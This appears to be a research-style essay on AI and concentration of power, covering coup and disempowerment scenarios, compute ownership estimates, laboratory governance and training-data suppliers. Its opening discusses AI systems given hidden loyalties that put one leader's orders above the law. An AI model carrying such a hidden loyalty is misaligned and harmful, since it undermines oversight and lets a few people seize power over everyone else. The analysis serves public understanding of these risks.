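Three accounts published in 2025 use versions of this argument but disagree about who ends up with the power. *AI-Enabled Coups*, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, is about a deliberate seizure of power. Coups have always needed soldiers to obey and officials to keep the government running afterwards, so enough refusals can defeat one. AI could let a few people, such as a head of state, military commanders or the executives of a laboratory, seize power without this help. The danger grows if AI systems put obedience to one leader above the law, if somebody has built hidden loyalties into them, or if a small group has exclusive access to the most capable systems. Control over training matters because training can determine whose orders a model follows. The paper recommends audits for hidden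 loyalties, wider access to powerful systems and rules against AI assistance with coups.

In Kulveit and colleagues' account, people could lose political influence to AI without anyone planning it. A company hands decisions to AI because its competitors do, and a government automates its army because rival states might. Some citizens may grow richer while losing their influence. Taxing AI profits to pay everyone an income would help with poverty, but citizens would depend on a state that no longer needed them. Eventually, even the people nominally in charge could lose control, because institutions would run on AI systems that humans can't understand or overrule.

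Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, in *The Intelligence Curse*, expect the winners to be states, laboratories and the owners of scarce resources such as land, energy and chips. This could happen without a conspiracy, as each of them stops investing in people who no longer bring in money. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) distinguishes misuse, where somebody intends the harm, from systemic risks, which no single actor intends. A coup is misuse, and gradual disempowerment is a systemic risk. The intelligence curse falls between the two, because people who cut school budgets do so deliberately, even if they never wanted citizens to become powerless.

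The curse in the title refers to countries that live on oil or minerals and neglect their populations. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and in each the same autocrat had ruled since the 1970s. Oman's child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while Equatorial Guinea's infant mortality was still 109 per thousand in 2010. Drago and Laine cite research that attributes the generosity of most Gulf monarchies, and Oman's in particular, to credible threats of revolt, but they argue that AI surveillance and autonomous drones could make revolt hopeless.

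Norway is a more encouraging case. Its oil fund holds more than $300,000 per citizen, and it was a stable democracy long before it found oil. A study of oil discoveries found that most states became less democratic afterwards, but that those with relatively strong democracies did not. This is evidence against the premise that elections and courts cannot last unless the state needs its citizens economically, but it doesn't refute the premise, because even an oil state needs human soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders.

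Public accounts can show whether the change is under way. Drago and Laine say that the curse will be taking hold when ordinary countries' revenues look more like those of Norway, which gets about 30 per cent of its revenue from oil, or Saudi Arabia, which gets about 75 per cent. In 2022, the average OECD country got 11.5 per cent of its revenue from corporate taxes. Kulveit and colleagues would also watch labour's share of national income, which has stayed near 60 per cent in the United States for over a century. Neither figure would prove that governments have stopped listening to their citizens, which would require comparing how governments treat them before and after the shift.

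### How quickly replacement could happen

*Why do we need social singularity* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for assuming that AI keeps progressing without interruption while human influence declines. A country with mass unemployment and political unrest might not keep building data centres on schedule.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the more familiar objection, that the change will be slow enough for institutions to adapt. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed societies but did not escape their control. Narayanan's slides on the essay divide the process into inventing a method, turning it into products, and getting people to reorganise their work around those products. Each stage has its own speed limit, so the full effects take decades. The argument therefore doesn't depend on AI models being weak. In a September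 2025 companion piece, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor criticised readers who had adopted their view because GPT-5 disappointed them.

*AI as Normal Technology* cites evidence that 40 per cent of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, rejects the label "normal". The adoption figures can't settle whether the label is right, because they describe a single month more than two years ago. Surveys repeated over several years would be a better test, provided they recorded how much work people do with AI as well as how many have tried it.

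Slow adoption of AI is a good objection to the arguments about the intelligence curse and gradual disempowerment, which both require AI to replace people across most of the economy. It offers much less protection against a coup, which might need AI only in a few military units and ministries. For a coup, the relevant evidence is how many people must still cooperate before an order takes effect, and military procurement records would show more about this than surveys of office workers.

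## Company records on who owns and directs the laboratories

To train a frontier model, a company needs compute and someone with the legal authority to decide what the training should aim for. Different parties often control the compute and hold that authority. Anthropic's seven founders can outvote all its other shareholders, but the company rents nearly all its chips, mainly from Amazon and Google. Records of chip sales and share ownership show how far each laboratory depends on such suppliers and who could legally overrule the people running it.

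### Who owns the chips

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to the research group Epoch AI. This is an estimate, because nobody keeps a public register of chips. Epoch AI starts with chip makers' reported sales, then divides the chips among buyers using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports of large purchases. Since chips differ in speed, it converts them into a common unit, the H100-equivalent, named after an Nvidia chip. Google's TPUv7 can do about 2.3 times as many operations a second as an H100, so each one counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI then runs a simulation many times, varying the uncertain inputs, and reports the middle result and a range that contains 90 per cent of the results.

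The estimates leave out chips smuggled into China. They also count a chip when its maker books the sale, which can be months before anyone switches it on. Ownership is a loose term here, because some data centres belong partly to outside investors or serve as security for loans. These errors could easily reverse the ranking of two companies with similar holdings, but they are probably too small to change the finding that five companies own most of the chips.

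### Who uses them

When a laboratory rents chips, Epoch AI counts the cloud company as their owner. To find out who trains models with them, it had to make a separate set of estimates. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers the research, training and everyday running of models at five laboratories in December 2025. (SpaceXAI is the former xAI, now part of Elon Musk's SpaceX.)

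| Laboratory | Compute used, in H100-equivalents | 90% range | Share of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 28.4% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 25.8% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 19.4% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 16.3% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 10.0% |

The ranges for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that either could have been first. OpenAI is the only one of the five to have published its capacity over several years. It reported 0.2 gigawatts of electrical power at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. SpaceXAI's range is narrow because most of its chips are in two well-studied data centres in Memphis. The figure for Anthropic is based partly on a guess in an internal OpenAI memo, which put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts.

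The amount of compute a company owns can differ from the amount its AI laboratory uses, for two reasons. OpenAI and Anthropic rent their chips because neither could afford to buy enough outright when it began to need them on this scale. The large owners also use their chips for other work. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute, roughly five million H100-equivalents. Google has said that about half of its capacity goes to its cloud business, and DeepMind shares the rest with products such as recommendation systems. Meta owned more compute than OpenAI rented, but used much of it to choose the posts and advertisements in people's feeds.

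Some compute is hard to assign to a single company. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its own chips for its cloud customers, and counting that compute might add a quarter to OpenAI's total. OpenAI gets part of the revenue but doesn't operate the chips, so Epoch AI leaves them out of the table.

### What the landlords could demand

A laboratory that rents computing power risks its supplier threatening to withdraw it to get better terms. At the end of 2025, a single Amazon campus in Indiana provided Anthropic with about 500,000 H100-equivalents, roughly two fifths of Anthropic's total. Anthropic could not have replaced that quickly if Amazon had threatened to withdraw it. But Amazon had filled the campus with Trainium2 chips of its own design, and would have needed another customer large enough to use them and willing to adapt its software to them. Because each company could have badly hurt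 the other, a threat from either would have been less believable.

Anthropic has also spread its risk across more suppliers. In 2026 it added the cloud company CoreWeave and agreed to pay a competitor, SpaceXAI, up to $15 billion a year to rent all of its Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of a second. Having several suppliers gives less protection when all of them are short of chips, and the hourly price of renting a chip rose by about 30 per cent during the first months of 2026.

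Several suppliers are also shareholders. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that Google committed up to $40 billion to Anthropic in April 2026, with $10 billion provided immediately and the rest dependent on milestones. When Anthropic sold shares to the public in November, Google bought about $10 billion more, and the financing Anthropic could still request from Google fell from $20 billion to $10 billion. Broadcom, which supplies computing equipment to Anthropic and has offered to help finance its rent, bought about $1 billion. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, estimates that Anthropic kept about $117 billion from the November sales. That much cash gives Anthropic better alternatives to its current suppliers, because it can buy its own chips or rent from another provider.

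A supplier that owns shares in its customer loses part of its investment if it ruins that customer, so these investments probably make hold-up less likely. Google's incentives are harder to judge from outside, because it would also gain if a competitor to its own models did badly.

### How concentrated is compute?

For the five laboratories, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index is:

809 + 668 + 377 + 264 + 101 = 2,219

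That is well above 1,800, the threshold for highly concentrated markets that US agencies set in their 2023 merger guidelines and that Akimitsu was still using in 2026. But any market of five firms scores at least 2,000, the figure for five firms of equal size. Defining the market as these five laboratories therefore puts it above the threshold however the chips are divided among them. The uncertainty about the chips matters little by comparison, since moving Google DeepMind to the top of its range and leaving the others unchanged raises the index only to about 2,450.

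A different definition of the market gives a very different number. Epoch AI put OpenAI's use at 10 to 15 per cent of the compute then operating in the world. At 10 per cent, the world total is 17.4 million H100-equivalents and the five laboratories use 35.2 per cent of it. Their contribution to an index of all AI compute is then the index among themselves multiplied by the square of that share:

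2,219 × 0.352² ≈ 275

At 15 per cent it would be about 620. This leaves out everybody else's use, but if no other user had more than 1 per cent of the total, the rest would add at most 65 to the lower figure.

Compute is more concentrated among its owners than among the laboratories that train frontier models with it. Google had about 25 per cent of all compute, Meta about 10, and Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle together 36. Even if those last three had equal shares, the squared shares of the five owners would add up to about 1,160, roughly four times the figure for the five laboratories at the 10 per cent estimate.

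The choice of market could decide a merger case. Under the 2023 guidelines, the agencies presume that a merger harms competition if it leaves the index above 1,800 and raises it by more than 100. A merger raises the index by twice the product of the two firms' shares. If Meta bought SpaceXAI's laboratory, the index among the five would rise by about 326, enough to trigger the presumption. In a market of all AI compute, it would rise by about 40 and remain far below 1,800. A lease can also raise the index, without any change in ownership. Moving Colossus 1 from SpaceXAI's total to Anthropic's would raise the December index among the five by about 140.

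Which of the two definitions is better depends on the purpose. A start-up that wants to train a model cares about all the chips it might rent, including those now used to recommend videos, because their owners could switch them to training for a high enough price. The narrow definition better fits a virologist selling her expertise, because chips outside the laboratories are no use to her.

The two definitions could also converge. OpenAI's compute quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock roughly tripled in 2025. In an illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20 per cent of the world's compute, and their share grows by a third each year. It reaches 40 per cent after two and a half years and about 80 per cent after five. If they split that 80 per cent equally, the index for all AI compute would be at least 3,200. The figure of 275 could therefore soon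 be out of date, although Epoch AI calls the illustration naive and chip makers may be unable to supply such growth.

### Votes at Anthropic

Compute doesn't come with a right to choose what a model learns. Amazon cannot tell Anthropic how Claude should answer a question about rent deposits, and its shares don't help it either. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed in October before selling shares to the public, sets up five classes of stock that separate money from votes almost completely:

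| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and the founders | One per share | Yes |
| N | Business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | "Certain limited matters" | No |

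The founders' voting majority depends on one Class F share. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that each founder's ordinary holding is about 240 million shares. The other share counts in the article imply that the seven founders together own roughly a tenth of the company. Each has pledged to give away 80 per cent of their holding. Together they would then own about 2 per cent of the company but still cast 50.1 per cent of the general votes, however many new shares Anthropic issued.

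No single founder has this power. The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, a Reuters report on a draft of the filing, explains that a majority of the seven founders decides how to vote the share. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, therefore needs the support of three of the other six. If no majority agrees, the share's votes divide in the same proportion as the Class A votes. For example, if the founders deadlock over a proposed merger and 70 per cent of the Class A votes favour it, so do 70 per cent of the share's votes, and the merger passes. Public shareholders can therefore decide a general vote only when the founders cannot agree. The share lapses if fewer than three of the seven remain in the founders' company for 90 days.

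Despite their majority, the founders normally choose only three of the board's seven members, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses the other four. Its trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic. In October the trust had four trustees and one vacancy: Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, the head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety.

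*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the trust has no authority over strategy or daily management. It acts through the directors it chooses. If its four directors wanted to delay a model and the chief executive refused, they could outvote the other three and replace him. The founders could not use their 50.1 per cent to remove those four, because Class F shares carry no vote on the trust's seats.

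This works only if the trust fills its seats. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) describes the board as it stood on 7 October, before the share sale. The trust's four seats were a majority, but one had been empty since May, so the trust had only three of the six directors. Because the chief executive could break a tie, the two Amodeis and the one director elected by investors could have won a vote against all three of the trust's directors.

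### Who could overrule the trust

Before the share sale, according to loops, nothing in Anthropic's charter allowed other shareholders to override the trust. They could convert the trust's special share into an ordinary one only with its consent and large majorities of several classes of stock. The trust also operates under an agreement that Anthropic had not published, and loops suspected that it allowed some very large majority of shareholders to dissolve the trust.

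The new structure gives employees some say in who controls the company. Mowshowitz concludes from a close reading of the October filing that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. On that reading, Class E gives employees a veto, because the founders cannot overrule the trust without them. In September, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described an early version of the plan in which employees' shares would break ties on some corporate issues. Popular AI describes the employees' votes as covering "specified protections". These accounts suggest that employees vote on how Anthropic governs itself, not on how Claude is trained.

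The staff might not be a very independent check, since they work for the founders and many presumably own shares whose value depends on the next release. But an employee who disagrees with the founders risks much less by voting than by resigning.

Trustees could face different temptations. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, quotes the legal scholar Kevin Frazier, who calls the arrangement a gamble on the character of five people, and notes that the founders helped choose the first trustees. Frazier also found no rule in the prospectus requiring a decision about releasing a dangerous model to go to the board. Day to day, then, the founders who work as executives have more control over Claude than the trust does. The trust matters if a dispute becomes serious enough for its directors to threaten somebody's job. It will matter much more once enough founders have left for Class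 F to lapse, because the trust's own share does not expire.

### OpenAI, Meta and SpaceX

At OpenAI, one body has the legal powers that Anthropic divides. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation owns 26 per cent of the commercial company but can appoint and remove all its directors, under terms agreed with California's attorney general in October 2025. Like Anthropic's founders, the foundation has far more control than its financial stake would normally bring. It also has a written power over releases, which the founders lack. Its Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release even when the model meets the company's own safety thresholds.

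An internal advisory group assesses a model's risks and makes recommendations. The chief executive, Sam Altman, or somebody designated in his place, still makes the first decision on whether the model is safe enough to release. The committee can then stop him, but it would have to act against a company in which the foundation holds a very valuable stake. Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the commercial board. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in non-profit law whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, thinks it would be hard for them not to be "dazzled by the potential for profits". Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, and Paul Christiano are more removed from the commercial board. Kolter serves only on the foundation's board, and Christiano, who joined that board in September 2026, attends the commercial one without a vote.

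A legal right to dismiss an executive also confers less control if the company cannot run without him. OpenAI's board removed Altman in November 2023 and had to take him back four days later, after staff revolted and investors pressured it.

Meta has nothing comparable. Mark Zuckerberg holds about 60 per cent of the votes through shares that carry extra votes, according to the trading platform Webull, so he can decide who sits on the board that supervises him. A founder with 13 per cent of a company's stock, at ten votes a share, casts 130 votes for every 87 cast by everyone else, or 60 per cent. If he sold four fifths of his holding and the buyers got one vote a share, he would have about 21 per cent of the votes. Such a founder has to keep a large fortune in the company to stay in charge, so he loses money himself if he runs it badly. Anthropic's founders could give nearly everything away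 and keep their majority, so they needn't worry about the share price, but they also escape one of the usual penalties for poor decisions.

Musk has similar control over SpaceX, and through it over SpaceXAI. SpaceX has two classes of shares. In the report carried by The Jerusalem Post, Reuters contrasted the company's recent share sale, which concentrated power in Musk, with Anthropic's plan to spread power among seven people. Only employees, customers, courts or governments could resist an order from Musk or Zuckerberg to change a model. At Anthropic and OpenAI, a formal body within the corporate structure could also refuse such an order.

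Investors seem content with founder control. In 2025, 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States had more than one class of stock. Lichtenberg cites the finance professor Jay Ritter, who found that since 1980, technology companies with more than one class have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. These figures don't prove that founder control helps, because strong companies may be able to insist on it, but they do suggest that shareholders are unlikely to force founders to give it up. Anthropic could tell buyers in its filing that they would generally be unable to affect any vote and still carry out the largest share sale on record.

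### Who writes the rules for a model's behaviour

Laboratories also write documents that set out how a model should behave everywhere, unlike a tenancy lawyer's criteria, which apply to one question at a time. OpenAI revised its document, the Model Spec, in October 2026. Anthropic uses its document, a constitution, in training Claude. Amanda Askell, a philosopher on Anthropic's staff, led the writing of the version it published in January 2026.

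A sentence in one of these documents can affect far more conversations than any data worker's checklist, because the laboratory can use it to produce and mark training examples on every subject. Suppose somebody replaces an instruction for the model to explain both sides of contested political questions with an instruction to decline them. Graders and marking programs throughout post-training can then start to reward refusals even if no rater changes her mind, and a rater who disagreed would be marking against the guide.

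Askell and the staff who draft the Model Spec have no right to keep the sentences they write, because they are employees and their executives can ask for another version. According to Popular AI, executives and staff at Anthropic decide how to build, train and moderate Claude, under a board that the trust and the founders elect. A trustee who disliked a passage in the constitution could offer advice, or help choose directors who would press for a change. OpenAI's safety committee could hold back a release until someone rewrote a passage it considered dangerous, but it would struggle to justify doing so over tone or politics.

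Shareholders, customers and data workers have no vote on either text. But because both companies publish them, outsiders can compare a model's behavior with what its maker promised and complain when the two differ. Public criticism, which requires no shares, got Fable 5's hidden safeguard changed within days.

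## Market records on the companies that supply human training data

Laboratories write the rules for how a model should behave, but they buy much of the data used to train models to follow them. Their suppliers include Mercor, Surge AI and Scale AI. Mercor, founded in 2023, was worth $20 billion by November 2026. Whether that value reflects economic power depends on how easily a laboratory could do without any one supplier. Two events, at Scale AI in 2025 and at Mercor in 2026, offer some evidence.

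### From an order to a contractor's pay

AI laboratories differ in who buys their human training data. The Information, a technology news site, reports that OpenAI has a central data team to manage its suppliers, while Anthropic has tried many different ones. At some laboratories, single teams or even single researchers sign their own contracts, worth from hundreds of thousands of dollars to millions.

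The supplier then finds people for the work. Mercor hires lawyers, doctors, bankers and consultants to write tests and marking guides, according to Fortune (2025). Everything the laboratory pays counts as the supplier's gross revenue. The gross margin is the percentage left after the supplier has paid its contractors and other direct costs. At Mercor's recent margin of 33 per cent, a $1 million order leaves it with about $330,000 to cover staff, offices and a large computing bill. Announcing the company's latest funding in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, chief executive Brendan Foody (2026) wrote that Mercor spends three times as much on running AI models as on employees' salaries.

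Suppliers also sell reinforcement-learning environments, which are simulated workplaces where a model practises tasks and gets feedback. Some imitate programs like Excel or Salesforce. A supplier can sell the same environment to several laboratories without paying experts again for each sale. In July 2026 Mercor bought Deeptune, a start-up that had spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications. Dina (2026) noted in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* that Mercor's chief executive was already a backer of Deeptune.

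Buyers of training data have become more careful about its quality. In November 2026 the Chinese business site Huxiu reported that model developers were running ablations, in which they train a model with and without some of the data and compare the results. Huxiu said the developers blacklisted suppliers whose data turned out to be poor.

### Mercor's revenue and payroll

The best public figures on any supplier are Mercor's, because The Information saw its financial documents in July 2026. Mercor's gross revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70 per cent more than in all of 2025. About 91 per cent of that, or $559 million, came from companies that make foundation models, the general-purpose models that others build products on. Mercor told potential investors that its top customers included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

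Larger revenue figures for Mercor are usually annualised, which means a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve. Mercor's annualised revenue passed $2 billion in June, after doubling in four months, according to 20VC's *Mercor CPO on Revenue Concentration from Frontier Labs* (2026). The research firm Sacra estimates that it reached $3 billion at the end of October. Because Mercor is growing so fast, these figures are far higher than its revenue in any actual year.

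The payroll figure comes from a New York Times article, reprinted as The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). Every day, Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million:

$4,000,000 ÷ 30,000 ≈ $133 per contractor per day

This average covers a wide range of pay rates. A physician might earn $133 in an hour, while someone on a general project might need a full day to earn that much. The average also can't be converted into a yearly income, because contractors' work starts and ends with the projects.

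About two thirds of Mercor's revenue goes to its contractors, according to the same financial documents, as relayed by 茄子 (2026) in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* and repeated by 周 (2026) in *揭秘Mercor*. Neither source independently checks the documents, but the New York Times payroll figure from August allows a rough check. If $4 million a day is two thirds of revenue, then revenue is $6 million a day, or about $2.2 billion a year. That fits reasonably well with Mercor's revenue in August, which was somewhere between the $2 billion of June and the $3 billion of October, though the fit would be worse if Mercor paid that much only on weekdays.

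### Surge AI, Scale AI and the missing market shares

Figures for the other suppliers are older and mostly come from press reports or the companies themselves:

| Supplier | Gross or reported revenue | Period | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercor | $614 million | First half of 2026 | Internal documents |
| Surge AI | More than $1 billion | 2024 | Press reports |
| Scale AI | $870 million | 2024 | Press reports |
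| Micro1 | More than $100 million, annualised | Late 2025 | Its chief executive |
| Turing | Unknown | | |
| Handshake AI | Unknown | | |

The figures for Surge and Scale are from *Feeding the machine*, which also describes Surge as profitable since its launch. An encyclopedia entry, *Surge AI*, lists the company's 2024 revenue as $1.2 billion and its 2025 staff as 110, which would be about $11 million of revenue per employee. Surge needs few employees because contractors do nearly all the work. They find it through a subsidiary, Data Annotation Tech, which pays around $30 an hour. Surge's customers include OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, which are mostly the same laboratories that Mercor serves.

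Buteau's *The Human Data Supply Chain Behind Frontier AI* reports that Turing started by supplying technical staff, while Handshake AI recruits through an employment network for students and graduates. Private companies don't have to publish accounts, and without comparable revenues for these two, nobody can calculate a reliable Herfindahl-Hirschman index for the market.

The size of the whole market is just as uncertain. In TechCrunch's *Micro1, a Scale AI competitor, touts crossing $100M ARR*, Micro1's chief executive, Ali Ansari, put it at $10 billion to $15 billion in late 2025 and expected it to reach nearly $100 billion within two years. Micro1 sells into that market, which gave him a reason to think it large. Hovde (2025), in *Foreign influence risks in the AI data annotation sector*, estimates that each leading laboratory spends roughly $1 billion a year on such data, which would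 total $5 billion for five laboratories. Mercor's annualised revenue was $760 million at the end of 2025, by Sacra's estimate. Its market share was therefore about 5 per cent if the market was worth Ansari's $15 billion, or 15 per cent if it was worth the $5 billion based on Hovde.

### What happened when Meta bought into Scale AI

In June 2025 Meta paid about $14 billion for 49 per cent of Scale AI and hired its chief executive. The purchase comes close to being a natural experiment, an event that researchers did not arrange but that changes only one thing, so they can observe its effect. Scale had the same contractors and software as the week before, but a competitor of its biggest customers now owned almost half of it.

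TechCrunch's *Micro1, a competitor to Scale AI, raises funds at $500M valuation* reports that OpenAI and Google both said they planned to cut ties with Scale. Google had been Scale's largest customer. Both presumably feared that their research would end up at Meta, though Scale denied sharing confidential information with Meta. A supplier learns a lot about what a laboratory is working on from the questions and marking guides it orders, and Buteau concludes that "neutrality is now part of the product".

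Other suppliers took the work quickly. Micro1's annualised revenue rose from $7 million at the start of 2025 to $50 million in September and more than $100 million by the end of the year. Mercor's rose from $34.6 million to $760 million over the same year. Together they added about $820 million, nearly as much as Scale's revenue in 2024.

Not all of that growth came from business that Scale lost. Mercor had already grown about 35-fold in 2024, before Meta invested in Scale, and laboratories were spending more on expert data regardless. Palazzolo, a reporter at The Information, notes that Scale had already missed its revenue and profit targets for 2024. It is unclear whether switching suppliers harmed any laboratory's training, because laboratories don't publish that information.

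Even so, the case is strong evidence that no laboratory needed Scale in particular. Scale was in much the same position as one of the nine interchangeable trainers. If it had been hard to replace, OpenAI and Google would have had to keep using it under its new owner, and Meta would have gained power over both of them. Meta gained no such power, because OpenAI and Google replaced Scale with other companies that recruit people to do similar work. The case therefore doesn't show that laboratories could manage without data suppliers altogether.

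### The breach at Mercor

In March 2026 Mercor suffered a supply-chain attack, in which intruders get in through third-party software or services. Huxiu reports that four terabytes of data leaked and that a class action followed. Meta suspended its work with Mercor and, according to 茄子, had still not resumed it in July.

Meta's departure did Mercor little visible harm. Mercor's annualised revenue doubled from $1 billion to $2 billion between about February and June, a period that includes the attack and the start of the pause. Mercor has not disclosed how much Meta had been spending, so it is impossible to tell whether Meta was a small customer or a large one whose orders other laboratories more than replaced.

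The other laboratories, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, had at least as much reason to worry about a leak as about Meta's stake in Scale, but Mercor was still naming them as top customers in July. This is probably the best evidence that Mercor is harder to replace than Scale was. 周's headline goes much further, calling Mercor an "outsourcing" company that can grip OpenAI and Anthropic by the throat. But the laboratories may have stayed because a security hole can be repaired and might have appeared at any supplier, so switching wouldn't necessarily have made them safer. Leaving Scale did solve a lasting problem, Meta's ownership.

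### Selling to Chinese laboratories

A supplier with other buyers is in a stronger bargaining position with an American laboratory. China's six largest AI laboratories spend about $500 million a year with American data suppliers, according to an estimate that Forbes reported in August 2026. The evidence for that estimate is weak. Forbes got it from two entrepreneurs, who said they got it from executives at Tencent and ByteDance, according to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026).

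There is better evidence that sales of some kind took place. In November the newsletter ChinaTalk named nine companies, including Mercor, Surge and Turing, in connection with Chinese laboratories' work, and reported data indicating that Mercor had sold software-engineering environments to Alibaba. The research firm SemiAnalysis believes that Surge sold environments to Moonshot and Z.ai, and that the environments played a major role in improving two of the laboratories' models.

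Foody has confirmed that Mercor has Chinese clients but says they account for less than 1 per cent of its revenue. He was answering criticism from Ansari of Micro1, a competitor, and from a founder of Scale, according to Куликова's *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*, which cites a Forbes article of December 2026. On revenue of $3 billion, that share is less than $30 million. If Foody and the Forbes estimate are both right, other suppliers sell at least 94 per cent of what the Chinese laboratories buy.

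Chinese laboratories are therefore a fairly weak alternative market for American data suppliers. On these estimates, the six largest together spend about half as much on American suppliers as one leading American laboratory spends on data. They can also buy from domestic suppliers such as UniPat, which Huxiu describes as less than a year old and reportedly discussing a valuation of $2.5 billion, with Alibaba and Tencent among the investors. Osawa reports in *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* that Mercor plans to open an office in Asia next year, so it evidently expects more business from the region.

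The American government could also close this market. Michael McCaul, a Republican congressman, wants suppliers to drop their Chinese customers if they want government contracts (King (2026), in *Top US data companies supplying data to Chinese AI*). Nothing has come of this so far. For now, the sales show a limit to what laboratories control. OpenAI can decide what goes into its own models, but it cannot easily stop a supplier from using what it has learned about making good training tasks to sell similar ones to a competitor.

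### Who depends on whom

The first argument that the suppliers have power is their owners' wealth. Forbes estimates that each of Mercor's three founders owns 21 per cent of the company, a stake worth $4.2 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Mercor’s $20 Billion Valuation Lifts Each Founder’s Estimated Wealth to $4.2 Billion* (2026). Edwin Chen still owns about three quarters of Surge, which was considering selling shares in 2025 at a valuation of $15 billion.

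Growth can produce enormous fortunes like these even where customers are free to leave. At a margin of a third, annual revenue of $3 billion would leave Mercor with $1 billion before its other costs. Investors valued it at twenty times that because they expect it to earn more. Mercor forecasts that its margin will rise to 46 per cent next year and 56 per cent in 2030.

The laboratories have an advantage over Mercor because it has few other large customers. If one laboratory provided a third of Mercor's revenue from model makers, losing that laboratory would cut Mercor's total revenue by 30 per cent, while the laboratory would lose one of several suppliers. The Information concluded that data start-ups seem to have no lasting protection against competitors. Palazzolo calls data-labelling companies important but "not absolutely crucial", and notes that customers have cut their spending before.

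The best argument that suppliers have power is that laboratories have little reason to haggle over the price of data. A billion dollars a year is a lot to spend on data, but Anthropic has agreed to pay a single competitor up to $15 billion a year to rent computing power. If a supplier that received a quarter of a laboratory's billion-dollar data budget raised its prices by a fifth, the laboratory might well pay the extra $50 million to avoid a delay in training a model. That would give the supplier some power, but probably not for long, because a rival could grow as quickly as Micro1, which went from $7 million to $100 million in a year.

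On balance, each supplier seems to depend on the laboratories more than the laboratories depend on it. Mercor's plans are consistent with this. It has told investors that start-ups and large companies will bring in more revenue than model makers by 2028, and that model makers will account for less than a third of revenue by 2030. Its fundraising documents already list Citi as a customer. Foody argues that such companies can train an open model for their own work with a fraction of a laboratory's resources. If he is right, losing a laboratory as a customer will harm Mercor less, and Mercor will also be helping the laboratories' customers to manage without them.

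Suppliers are in a much stronger position with their own contractors. Foody says Mercor's network has more than five million experts, while the company pays 30,000 on a given day, or about 0.6 per cent. Most of the five million couldn't do a given specialist's job, but Mercor can nearly always find someone else for general work. A worker whose only other offers come from similar suppliers faces something close to monopsony.

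In November 2025 Mercor ended a project called Musen, which involved thousands of contractors, and offered them places on a new one at $16 an hour instead of $21. *World's youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts* (Ngo, 2025) reports that the company defended the change as a way to give them steadier work. If a client had paid $31.50 an hour for both projects, Mercor's margin would have risen from 33 to 49 per cent. The actual price is not public, and the client may have asked for a lower price on the new project.

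## Surveys and interviews of data workers

Thousands of contractors accepted Mercor's pay cut and joined the $16 project. Surveys and interviews help explain why people accept such terms and how much influence they then have over the work. The participants include raters earning $14 an hour, as well as lawyers, scientists and screenwriters, some of whom earn far more.

### Low-paid workers in the United States and Egypt

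The Communications Workers of America (CWA), a trade union, and TechEquity, an advocacy group, surveyed American data workers between April and July 2025. They tested the questions on members of the Alphabet Workers Union, which is part of CWA, then distributed the survey through social media and workers' own networks. The 160 respondents worked for 28 suppliers, most often Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and WeLocalize. Fifteen respondents also gave interviews, including several who rated search results or chatbot replies for Google.

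Median pay was $15 an hour, for a median of 29 paid hours a week. Two thirds also spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, a quarter spent more than eight, and only 30 per cent received any pay for this time. A worker with the median pay and hours who waited another eight hours for nothing would earn:

($15 × 29) ÷ (29 + 8) ≈ $11.76 an hour

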